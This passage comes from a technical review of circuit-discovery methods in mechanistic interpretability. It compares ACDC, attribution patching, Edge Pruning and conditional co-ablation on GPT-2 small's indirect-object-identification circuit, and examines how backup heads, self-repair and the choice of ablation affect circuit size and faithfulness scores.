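With a threshold about 14 times lower, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. The larger circuit included the negative name-movers and the previous-token heads, along with many heads outside the 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues don't report how many backups it contained. A lower threshold lets in weak components of every kind, so it doesn't separate backups from heads that matter a little. The choice of metric also affects what ACDC can find, since no threshold recovered the negative name-movers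 when the researchers used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence.

### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from a gradient, which gives the change in the metric for a very small change in each component's output. If x is a component's output on the intact sentence, x̃ its output on the corrupted one and L the metric, then

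estimated effect = (x̃ − x) · ∂L/∂x

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges.

The gradient measures the effect of a small change to one head while the rest of the model still works. In the OR gate, a small change in either input makes no difference while the other is on, so both heads have a gradient of zero. The gradient-based method that Conmy and colleagues tested therefore kept neither head. A fully dormant backup also has a gradient of zero.

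EAP-IG, a variant that Hanna and colleagues published in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the intact and corrupted values. In principle this can reveal an OR gate, but only if both inputs change together. When x and y fall together from 1 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so each head gets an average of 0.5. If x falls while y stays at 1, the slope is 0 throughout.

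Gong and colleagues tested a version of EAP-IG that scores heads and changes one attention layer at a time. Name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 therefore stayed intact while the method scored the backups in layers 10 and 11. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranked a documented backup above another head, was 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. Plain attribution patching reached 0.650.

### Learning which edges to keep

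Edge Pruning gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjusts all the masks by gradient descent. The training rewards a circuit for reproducing the model's output and penalises it for every edge it keeps.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves only one input per OR gate. The circuit needs one input to be faithful, and the penalty removes the rest. Which input remains depends on the masks' starting values. In the toy OR gate of Conmy and colleagues, another mask-learning method also kept only one of the two heads, along with several nodes that the gate didn't need. A fully dormant backup adds nothing to faithfulness while the primary head is in the circuit, so the penalty should remove it as well.

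These methods date from 2023 and 2024, and no single successor has replaced them. ACDC is the slowest. A coarse run on the IOI task took eight minutes on one GPU, and runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The 2026 studies in the previous section used EAP-IG, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, and only one study also ran ACDC. Most of the newer work on redundancy corrects these methods or adds a second measurement to them.

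### Two corrections to the gradient

A gradient can also underestimate a primary head's effect. Suppose a head directly raises the right answer's logit with a slope of +1, but a later MLP layer cancels this with a slope of −1. The total gradient is zero, so the head appears to do nothing.

GradDrop is part of AtP*, a method that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, the pass that blocks the cancelling MLP gives the head a slope of 1, while the others still give 0. The pass that blocks the head's own layer carries no information about the head, so the method divides by 11 instead of 12. The head scores 1/11, or about 0.09, which ranks it above a head that has no effect.

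GradDrop doesn't help find a dormant backup, because it blocks layers only in the backward pass. The primary heads are still working, so the backup's gradient is still zero. On the eight documented IOI backups, Gong and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC of 0.665, slightly above plain attribution patching, and none of the eight highest-ranked heads was a documented backup. Their test excluded the primary heads, so it provides little evidence of how well GradDrop corrects for cancellation.

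GIM, which Edin and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses redundancy inside the attention mechanism. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, a function that makes them add up to 1, so lowering the weight on one token raises the weights on the others. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If an experimenter blocks one token, all the attention moves to the other and the head's output stays the same. The gradient with respect to the first token's attention score is

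a₁(v₁ − o)

where a₁ is the weight on the token, v₁ is what the token supplies and o is the head's output. Here v₁ equals o, so the gradient is zero. Both tokens look unimportant, and so do any earlier heads that directed attention to them.

GIM changes how gradients pass backwards through the model to account for interactions like this softmax redistribution. But two tokens replacing each other within one head is a different problem from one head replacing another. Gong and colleagues mention GIM but did not test it on the IOI backups.

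### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues describe a circuit as a combination of three gates, which differ in how a component depends on its inputs. Noising replaces intact signals with corrupted ones, and denoising does the reverse.

| Gate | The component works if | Inputs found by noising | Inputs found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs are present | All | One or none |
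| OR | At least one input is present | One or none | All |
| ADDER | Each input adds its own share | All | All |

With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning find only one input of an OR gate, and EAP finds none. With denoising, the same is true of AND gates.

Chen, Yang and colleagues derive minimum circuit sizes from this. A faithful circuit needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. They call a circuit complete if the model fails once the circuit is removed, which differs from Wang and colleagues' test. A complete circuit needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. An OR gate with eight interchangeable inputs therefore adds one edge to the smallest faithful circuit and eight to the smallest complete one. These counts apply only to gates that feed the output directly. If a gate's result passes through a single edge, cutting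 that edge disables the gate however many inputs it has.

To find all three gates, the researchers combined noising with denoising in each existing method. For ACDC, they added the changes in KL divergence from the two kinds of run and compared the sum with the threshold. For EAP, they added the gradient estimates from the intact and the corrupted sentence. For Edge Pruning, they trained two masks separately and averaged them, because training on both objectives at once made the gradients interfere. They also labeled each edge by which search found it. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds to an OR gate, and one that both find to an ADDER gate.

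Chen, Yang and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with three tasks, which were IOI, completing a year, and grammatical agreement. They fixed the number of edges in advance, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000, so their experiments can't show how much larger a complete circuit has to be. At equal size, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone. The improvement was largest for EAP, as expected, since it otherwise finds no OR inputs. Faithfulness stayed about the same for ACDC and Edge Pruning and improved for EAP. Denoising alone produced less faithful circuits. The researchers acknowledge that their contribution is largely theoretical, since faithfulness was mostly unchanged.

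The combined circuits also varied less between runs. The researchers found 30 circuits with each method and counted how many edges differed between pairs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs found by noising alone differed by about 90 more edges than pairs found by the combined search for Edge Pruning, 22 more for ACDC and 5 more for EAP. An arbitrary choice among OR inputs would produce this pattern. For Edge Pruning, though, averaging two separately trained masks could reduce the variation by itself.

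It is less clear that the method finds backup heads. In the IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name-mover. The edges from the three name-movers to the output counted as ADDER edges. None of these examples has a name-mover and its backup as alternative inputs to one gate. This is expected, because denoising has no useful output to restore if a head was dormant in the intact run. Combining noising with denoising should therefore find redundant heads that are active together, but not heads that start working only after an ablation.

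The share of OR edges found also depends on the discovery method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges. We can't yet say what fraction of a circuit is redundant without naming the method used.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed a search specifically for heads that become important after an ablation. The researcher first supplies a set S of primary heads. The method ablates each other head u in the intact model and records the change in the logits. It then ablates all of S, ablates u as well, and records the further change. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

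score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S∪u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ stands for the logits of the intact model, and the subscripts show which heads are ablated. E converts a list of logit changes v into one number:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

In this formula, pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average logit change weighted by those probabilities. E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted toward likely tokens and averaged over all prompts. An equal shift in every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and correctly gives E = 0. Researchers can compute E without specifying the right answer.

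Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 95 percent and "John" 5 percent. Ablating a certain head changes nothing while the name-movers work, but lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2.1 once they are removed. The head's score is 0.95 × 0.05 × 2.1² − 0, or about 0.21. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, even if its effect is large.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in the intact model. They use a model of the form

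logits = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where q is 1 while the primary heads work and 0 when they are gone, b is the backup's activity and w is a push towards the right answer. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero, exactly as for a head that isn't in the formula at all. If the two heads are also equally active, any score based on a single head's activity, gradient or ablation effect has to rank them equally. With q = 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes the push and ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

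The change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of all the interactions between that head and the primary heads. An interaction is the part of a group's joint effect that the effects of smaller groups don't explain. With three name-movers, each candidate head has seven interactions (three pairs, three triples and one group of four). Co-ablation measures their sum for all 141 candidates with 283 evaluations. Measuring only the pairs takes 567 evaluations and was slightly less accurate, with a ROC-AUC of 0.927 instead of 0.941.

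### How well does it find the IOI backups?

Gong and colleagues used 96 IOI sentences, zero ablation and the eight documented backups as the right answers. They also applied the before-and-after comparison to the two gradient methods:

| Measure of importance | Intact model | After removing the name-movers | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
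| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The figures are ROC-AUC. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model with and without its name-movers, and the choice of measure matters much less. Scores from the model without name-movers aren't enough on their own, because heads that were already important before the removal also score highly there.

The result depends on removing the right heads. The matched wrong sets described earlier scored only about 0.40, while supplying one of the three name-movers still gave 0.94. Adding irrelevant heads to the correct set lowered the score, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. When the researchers fixed the divisors in every normalisation step, the score rose to 0.983.

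A ROC-AUC of 0.941 can make the ranking look better than it is when only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. The top eight heads in the ranking include four of them, and the top twenty include about six. The other highly ranked heads aren't necessarily errors, since the list of documented backups depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

The documented list also came from a name-mover knockout, which gives a method based on the same knockout an advantage on it, so Gong and colleagues built a second list without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Of the five they found, three were documented backups and the others were 11.1 and 11.6. Co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and ablating single heads scored 0.444. Head 11.6 is also the one that Ahmad and colleagues counted as a backup.

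In the intact model, 0.665 was the best score only among methods that score each head separately. Co-activation, which ranks heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name-movers, scored 0.93 without any ablation. The proof doesn't rule this out, because co-activation compares heads with one another. But co-activation did well partly because it favours late layers. Among heads in layers 9 to 11, where all the documented backups are, its score fell to 0.776, while co-ablation still scored 0.909.

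Two other papers from 2026 address redundancy that single-component scores miss. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu uses co-activation to propose groups of heads and ablation to test them. Gong and colleagues point out that co-activation doesn't depend on any particular failure, so it can find heads that work together without showing which would take over if another failed. Ye, in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, argues that redundancy within layers can invert an attribution ranking. In the sorting experiments described earlier, joint ablation showed that a group of components mattered but didn't identify which of them were dormant.

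### Do the heads it finds carry the repair?

A head can become more important after an ablation without causing the recovery, so Gong and colleagues ran three further tests on the top eight heads from each method.

The freezing test repeats the earlier experiment on the documented backups. It removes the name-movers, holds each set of eight heads at their intact outputs, and measures how much further the logit difference falls. The completion test adds the eight heads to a circuit without backups, then compares how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the full model when the name-movers are removed. The gap between the two falls is the incompleteness, which was 0.47 before any heads were added. The knockout test removes the eight heads together with the name-movers and measures how far the resulting logit difference is from the one after removing the documented backups.

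| How the eight heads were chosen | Documented backups among them | Loss from freezing | Incompleteness | Distance in knockout test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ablation effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

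The freezing test is good evidence that the heads found by co-ablation contribute to the recovery. It doesn't show that co-ablation finds the best set, because the heads chosen by co-activation and GradDrop caused larger losses. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a larger loss doesn't mean a better match to the missing part of the circuit.

Adding eight heads roughly halved the incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24, and did slightly better than the documented circuit. The heads chosen only by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, though only one of them is a documented backup. GradDrop's heads reduced it to 0.31 and included no documented backups. A circuit can evidently come closer to the model's response without containing the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups. The test covers only the removal of all three name-movers, so it is much narrower than the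 original completeness criterion. The remaining gap isn't small. In the main experiment, removing the name-movers lowered the full model's logit difference by only 0.28, although that experiment used zero ablation and the completion test used mean ablation.

Gong and colleagues describe the knockout result as a close match to the documented backups, but a distance of 0.99 seems large for a close match, given that removing the name-movers and all eight documented backups lowers the logit difference by 1.30. Random heads were only somewhat further away, at 1.24.

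### Limits

Co-ablation requires knowing the primary heads first. Earlier work had already identified them for the IOI task. For a new behaviour, a researcher would have to find them with an older method, and any irrelevant heads in that first circuit would make the search for backups less accurate.

The documented backups in GPT-2 small are also the only labelled set Gong and colleagues had for checking the ranking. To test it more widely, they removed four kinds of primary heads in turn: name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. They then froze each remaining head on its own to measure how much repair it carried. They used three sentence or sequence templates for each kind, which gave twelve cases.

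The scores and the measured repair were positively correlated in eleven of the twelve, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, with a 95 percent interval from 0.047 to 0.201. Even for the name-movers it was 0.204, and for duplicate-token heads it was 0.030. A correlation this weak suggests that the score contains some information about repair in general, but it can't reliably identify which individual head does the repairing. In a less demanding test on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, groups of heads chosen by co-ablation did better than random groups.

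The score also doesn't determine how many backups to include. It ranks every head, and Gong and colleagues added eight, the same number as in the documented list. One could add the new heads to S and repeat the search to look for heads that respond only when the backups fail too. The measurements from the intact model can be reused, but each round would still need a cut-off, and the size of the final circuit would depend on it.

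## How much does circuit size depend on the ablation method?

The ablation method can determine whether a circuit counts as faithful, and therefore how many heads or edges it needs. When Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head IOI circuit, it retained 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several other reasonable ways, and some scores were above 100 percent or below 0.

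Faithfulness scores affect circuit size because researchers usually stop adding edges once the score reaches a target. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common procedure as taking the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a chosen faithfulness, generally at least 80 percent. If a harsher ablation lowers every score, researchers have to include more edges to reach the same target.

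### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination.

| Choice | Main options | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a component | Layer, head, neuron | Not varied |
| What to cut | A component's whole output, one edge, or one path from input to output | Higher with edges than with whole outputs |
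| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, random noise | Lower with resample than with mean |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or only run each head where the circuit specifies | Lower when all positions are alike |
| Direction | Damage an intact run, or restore a corrupted one | Not varied |
| What to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it | Not varied |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues matched the description more closely by cutting individual edges at those positions. The median score was then well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" by more than the full model does. That result might have led a researcher to look for missing components that oppose the right answer.

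Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers ablated whole heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of every head outside the circuit, at all positions, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 1.44, compared with 0.46 in Wang and colleagues' test. If the full model's logit difference was again about 3.56, the circuit retained about 60 percent of it, down from 87 percent in the original test. It would then miss an 80 percent target that it originally met. The two tests differ in both the replacement value and the treatment of positions, so we can't attribute the gap to either one.

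The direction of the test also matters, even when the aim is the same. Researchers can noise everything outside the circuit or denoise only the circuit's heads. Miller and colleagues point out that with denoising, the restored signal can travel through edges outside the circuit. Denoising is therefore a weaker test of a circuit defined by its edges.

A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged across sentences. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so dividing one by the other gives the circuit a score of 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75 + 200) / 2 = 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. Some individual sentences scored in the tens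 of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean for ablation.

### Edges that help without being counted

Whether the test ablates everything except the selected edges can matter even more for circuits found by automated searches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in the prompt, so after A B C D and a later A B C, the right answer is D.

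Each circuit was scored in two ways. The strict test keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. The loose test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, and accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under it. A paper that counts only selected edges but uses the loose test therefore reports the performance of a much larger circuit than the one it counted.

Cutting individual edges raised the score for the IOI circuit but lowered it here. Extra edges can help or hurt performance, so there is no standard way to convert one kind of score into the other.

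Bayat Makou and colleagues also varied how common the copied tokens were in the training text. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, even though the task and search method stayed the same. But the edges found for one frequency range also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The extra edges for rare tokens are therefore poor evidence that the models use additional mechanisms for those tokens.

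### Three ways a replacement changes circuit size

A replacement value can provoke more or less self-repair, remove more or less of the information that the task uses, or damage later components by giving them an input they don't expect. Suppose a search keeps any head whose ablation lowers the score by at least 0.1:

| What happens when the search ablates the head | Fall in score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
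| The model loses information worth 0.12, and later components don't respond | 0.12 | Keep |
| The model loses the same information, but later components make up 0.05 | 0.07 | Leave out |
| The head carried only something that is the same on every prompt, worth 0.12 | 0.12 with zero ablation, 0 with mean ablation | Depends on the ablation |
| The head carried nothing useful, but its replacement misleads later components | 0.12 | Keep |

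In this kind of search, self-repair makes the circuit smaller, while ablations that remove more information or do more damage make it larger. Self-repair here includes the effect of the final LayerNorm's rescaling, which also varies with the type of ablation.

Miller and colleagues give an example in which only the information changes. They used Tracr, which compiles short programs into small transformers, so the true computation is known in advance. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and only one attention head contributes to the result. That head uses the edge from the input only to get each token's position.

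Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation preserves the positional information that the edge carries. Zero ablation destroys it, so the correct circuit must include the edge and is one edge larger than with resample ablation, even though the model contains no backup head that could respond.

Conmy and colleagues had tested search methods that used resample ablation but treated the larger circuit as correct, so the methods appeared to miss an edge. Once Miller and colleagues used the circuit that matched resample ablation as the standard and made all three search methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly. They apply the same reasoning to the IOI task. A circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all if it is tested with zero ablation, but not if it is tested with mean ablation, which preserves that behavior.

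### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to reduce the damage. They replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's output is set to a. L measures the difference between the two predictions, and E averages it over the task's prompts. Li and Janson use KL divergence for L in their circuit experiments. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

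The constant a* is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, and neither can have a lower average loss than a*, because a* is the constant with the lowest average loss. Resampling from a randomly chosen prompt can't do better either, because its loss is an average over many fixed values, each with an average loss at least as high as that of a*.

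Li and Janson distinguish this random resampling from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching prompt. For the IOI task, random resampling replaces a head's output with its output on any other IOI sentence, which has its own right answer. Counterfactual ablation, like the resample ablation of Miller and colleagues, uses the same sentence with three unrelated names. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, counterfactual ablation removes less information, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

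One study compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, first for single heads and MLP layers and then for whole circuits. For each of four methods, it searched for the circuit with the lowest loss at a given number of edges.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's, for the median component | Loss of the best IOI circuit with 1,000 edges (optimal = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | Not compared |
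| Random resample | 17.7% | 8.3 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 2.6 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 100% | 1 |

The last column compares losses at equal size, but it also implies that mean ablation needs more than 1,000 edges to match the loss that optimal ablation gives at 1,000. How many more depends on how quickly the loss falls as the circuit grows. Fewer edges wouldn't be enough, because allowing a circuit more edges can't make the best available loss worse.

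Circuit size also depends on the search method. Under counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson's method found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a loss of 0.220. This was 52 percent fewer edges than in the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss, which must therefore have had about 800. Reported sizes can thus differ by a factor of two even when the model, task, ablation and target are the same.

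Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is also a fairer way to evaluate circuits that people found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the hand-made one has 29 percent less loss, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits have 84 to 85 percent less. They take this as a sign that, under the other methods, damage done by the replacements adds to a good circuit's loss. The argument assumes that the hand-made IOI circuit is close to correct, which is open to question.

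Optimal ablation may also encourage self-repair. Li and Janson choose the constant while later components can still respond to it, so the search can favour a value that activates backup heads. For a name-mover, the least harmful constant might be one that makes the backups respond as they would if nothing had yet copied the name. A low loss could then mean that the replacement does little damage, that it triggers a lot of repair, or both.

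They say that the extra loss under zero, mean or random resample ablation comes entirely from "spoofing", where a replacement inserts misleading information. This is true only if "spoofing" covers every difference between two uninformative replacements, including differences in self-repair. They also treat removing anything constant across prompts as damage. For Miller and colleagues, that removal can be part of what defines the task, as with the token positions in the compiled model.

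### Random noise

Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which adds random noise to the vectors for a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores one part of the model to see whether the answer "Paris" returns. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with replacements taken from another prompt. Miller and colleagues cite them as warning that noise and zero ablation can push a model far outside its normal states. Li and Janson list them among those who recommend counterfactual replacements.

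Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, using an optimal constant in place of noise. They restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the last token of the prompt:

| Share of the lost probability recovered | Noise | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value for any five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With a cut-off of 5 percent, the average group in the middle of the model would count as important under noise but not under optimal ablation. Li and Janson trained the constant to maximize recovery, which partly explains the higher peak under optimal ablation. It can't explain the lower values in the middle layers, which suggest that noise makes more of the model look relevant.

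### Interaction effects

Noising and denoising can rank the same heads very differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two measurements the interaction effect:

interaction = [Y(clean) − Y(clean, head corrupted)] − [Y(corrupted, head clean) − Y(corrupted)]

Y is the logit difference. The first bracket is the noising effect and the second is the denoising effect. If the head's contribution simply added to everything else, the two effects would be equal and the interaction would be zero.

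They measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, using sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted versions. These are five of the heads, with ranks from most helpful to most harmful:

| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
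| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |

Head 9.9 adds a lot when it is the only head with the right information, but corrupting it in the intact model has little effect. Corrupting head 9.6 in the intact model even improves the logit difference. Induction heads, by contrast, add little on their own but matter in the intact model, because their signal is useful only when later heads are also working normally.

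A circuit made of the 26 heads with the highest noising effects leaves out head 9.6, one of the three name-movers. A circuit made of the 26 heads with the highest denoising effects includes all three name-movers but leaves out eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. Circuits of the same size can therefore contain very different heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what determines the size of the interaction:

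interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches later layers by another route. H̄, the average curvature of the later computation, measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. If the later computation only adds its inputs, H̄ and the interaction are both zero. Otherwise, replacements from a very different prompt tend to produce larger interactions.

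The choice of corrupted sentence affects how closely noising and denoising effects agree. When the corrupted sentence used unrelated names, the rank correlation between the two effects across heads was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the researchers just swapped the two names in the sentence, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92.

The rankings agree more closely with swapped names, but the resulting circuit isn't necessarily better. All four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising effect, including head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so the replacement leaves much of the induction heads' signal in place.

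Compiled models are poorly suited to studying redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. A search method can therefore do well on such programs even if it can't handle redundancy in a trained model.

Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they shift the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The effect of ablating everything outside a circuit therefore depends on the circuit as well as on the heads ablated.

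### Can one separate self-repair from damage?

The compiled model isolates the effect of removing information, and the comparison using swapped names comes fairly close to doing so. The evidence on self-repair is harder to interpret because researchers have usually changed the ablation and the measurement at the same time.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation to compare each backup head's noising effect before and after they ablated the three name-movers. The effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02. The effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24, while those of 10.6 and 11.9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. By this test, several of the eight documented backups hardly respond to the loss of the name-movers.

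This doesn't show that resample ablation causes less self-repair than the mean ablation Wang and colleagues used. They selected the backups by a measure close to direct effect, whereas a noising effect includes the responses of later components. If later heads make up for the loss of head 10.10, the head could contribute more after the knockout even though removing it does no more damage than before.

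Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide a better comparison, using the task of completing a year with a later one. They ablated pairs of early MLP layers in GPT-2 small using two methods and kept everything else the same. With mean ablation, removing layer 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and removing layer 2 reduced it by 0.517, but removing both reduced it by 1.107, or 0.216 more than the sum. With resample ablation, the excess was 0.194. For layers 2 and 3, the excess was 0.134 with mean ablation and 0.087 with resample ablation.

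The two layers in each pair evidently overlap in function under either ablation, although the measured overlap differs between ablations by about 10 percent for one pair and 35 percent for the other. These results cover only one task in one small model, and the overlap doesn't establish that either layer changes its output when the other is missing.

The damage done by replacement activations is easiest to see when one ablates the whole model. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating everything gave about 33 percent accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. Resample-ablating everything gave 0 percent, because the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and favored that sport. A circuit can therefore score low under resample ablation because the replacements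 outside it push the model toward a wrong answer.

One could separate damage from self-repair within a circuit by applying each type of ablation twice, once with later components free to respond and once with their outputs frozen. The frozen run would show the direct loss, and the difference between the runs would show the net response of later components. Because that net response can combine repair with damage, one would then have to examine those components individually. None of the circuit comparisons described here includes this test.

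### What benchmarks prescribe

The MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, fixes many of these choices. It pairs every prompt with a predetermined counterfactual prompt and uses the activations from that prompt as replacements. It also requires a circuit at each of ten maximum sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, so that a method's score doesn't depend on a single threshold.

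They also used EAP to find circuits with three kinds of ablation, but always used counterfactual ablation to measure how far the circuits' faithfulness departed from 1:

| Ablation used to find the circuits | Distance from the model on IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance from the model on IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Recovery of a known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
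| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation did much better than the other two methods in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search used the same ablation as the test. The last column comes from a model they trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so its score doesn't depend on an ablation during testing. There, counterfactual ablation did slightly worse than the other two. The benchmark lets researchers compare methods under one definition of the task, but it doesn't show that this definition finds the most accurate circuit.

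The result for optimal ablation also doesn't fully test Li and Janson's method, which adjusts the constants and the circuit together. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues learned the constants separately and then ran EAP.

### What a paper needs to state

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form in which one defines it: edge by edge if it consists of edges, and at particular token positions if it specifies them. Beyond that, they ask researchers to describe the procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, a sufficient description would look like this:

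| Item | The 26-head IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Size, with unit and total | 26 of 144 heads |
| Parts left running but not counted | All MLP layers |
| Prompts | Two-name sentences from 15 templates |
| Replacement value | Mean output for each template and token position |
| Source of the replacement | Sentences with three unrelated names, about seven per template |
| What the test ablates | Heads outside the circuit, and circuit heads at positions it doesn't specify |
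| Score | Average logit difference of the circuit divided by that of the model, 87% |
| How heads got in | Path patching by hand, with a 2% cut-off for backups |

Comparing circuit sizes requires as much care with the prompts as with the replacement value. Rai and colleagues found circuits for seven variants of the IOI task, for example with three people instead of two, and tested each circuit on related variants. Of 21 pairs of variants across three models, only 3 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. "The IOI task" is therefore too loose a description for comparing sizes.

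Papers that use an automated search should also report the algorithm, the stopping rule and the variation between runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. A curve of faithfulness against circuit size is more useful than a single point, because readers can look up the circuit size at whatever faithfulness target another paper used.

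When two papers use different ablations, researchers can compare the circuits by testing both under each ablation. If the smaller circuit scores at least as well as the larger one under both, it has a real advantage. If each circuit does better only under the ablation used to find it, the difference in size may come from the choice of ablation.

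## Does self-repair grow with model size?

Researchers have observed self-repair in models with 117 million to 9 billion parameters, but their methods of measuring it differ too much to show a trend. The few comparisons that use one method across several sizes show no steady increase.

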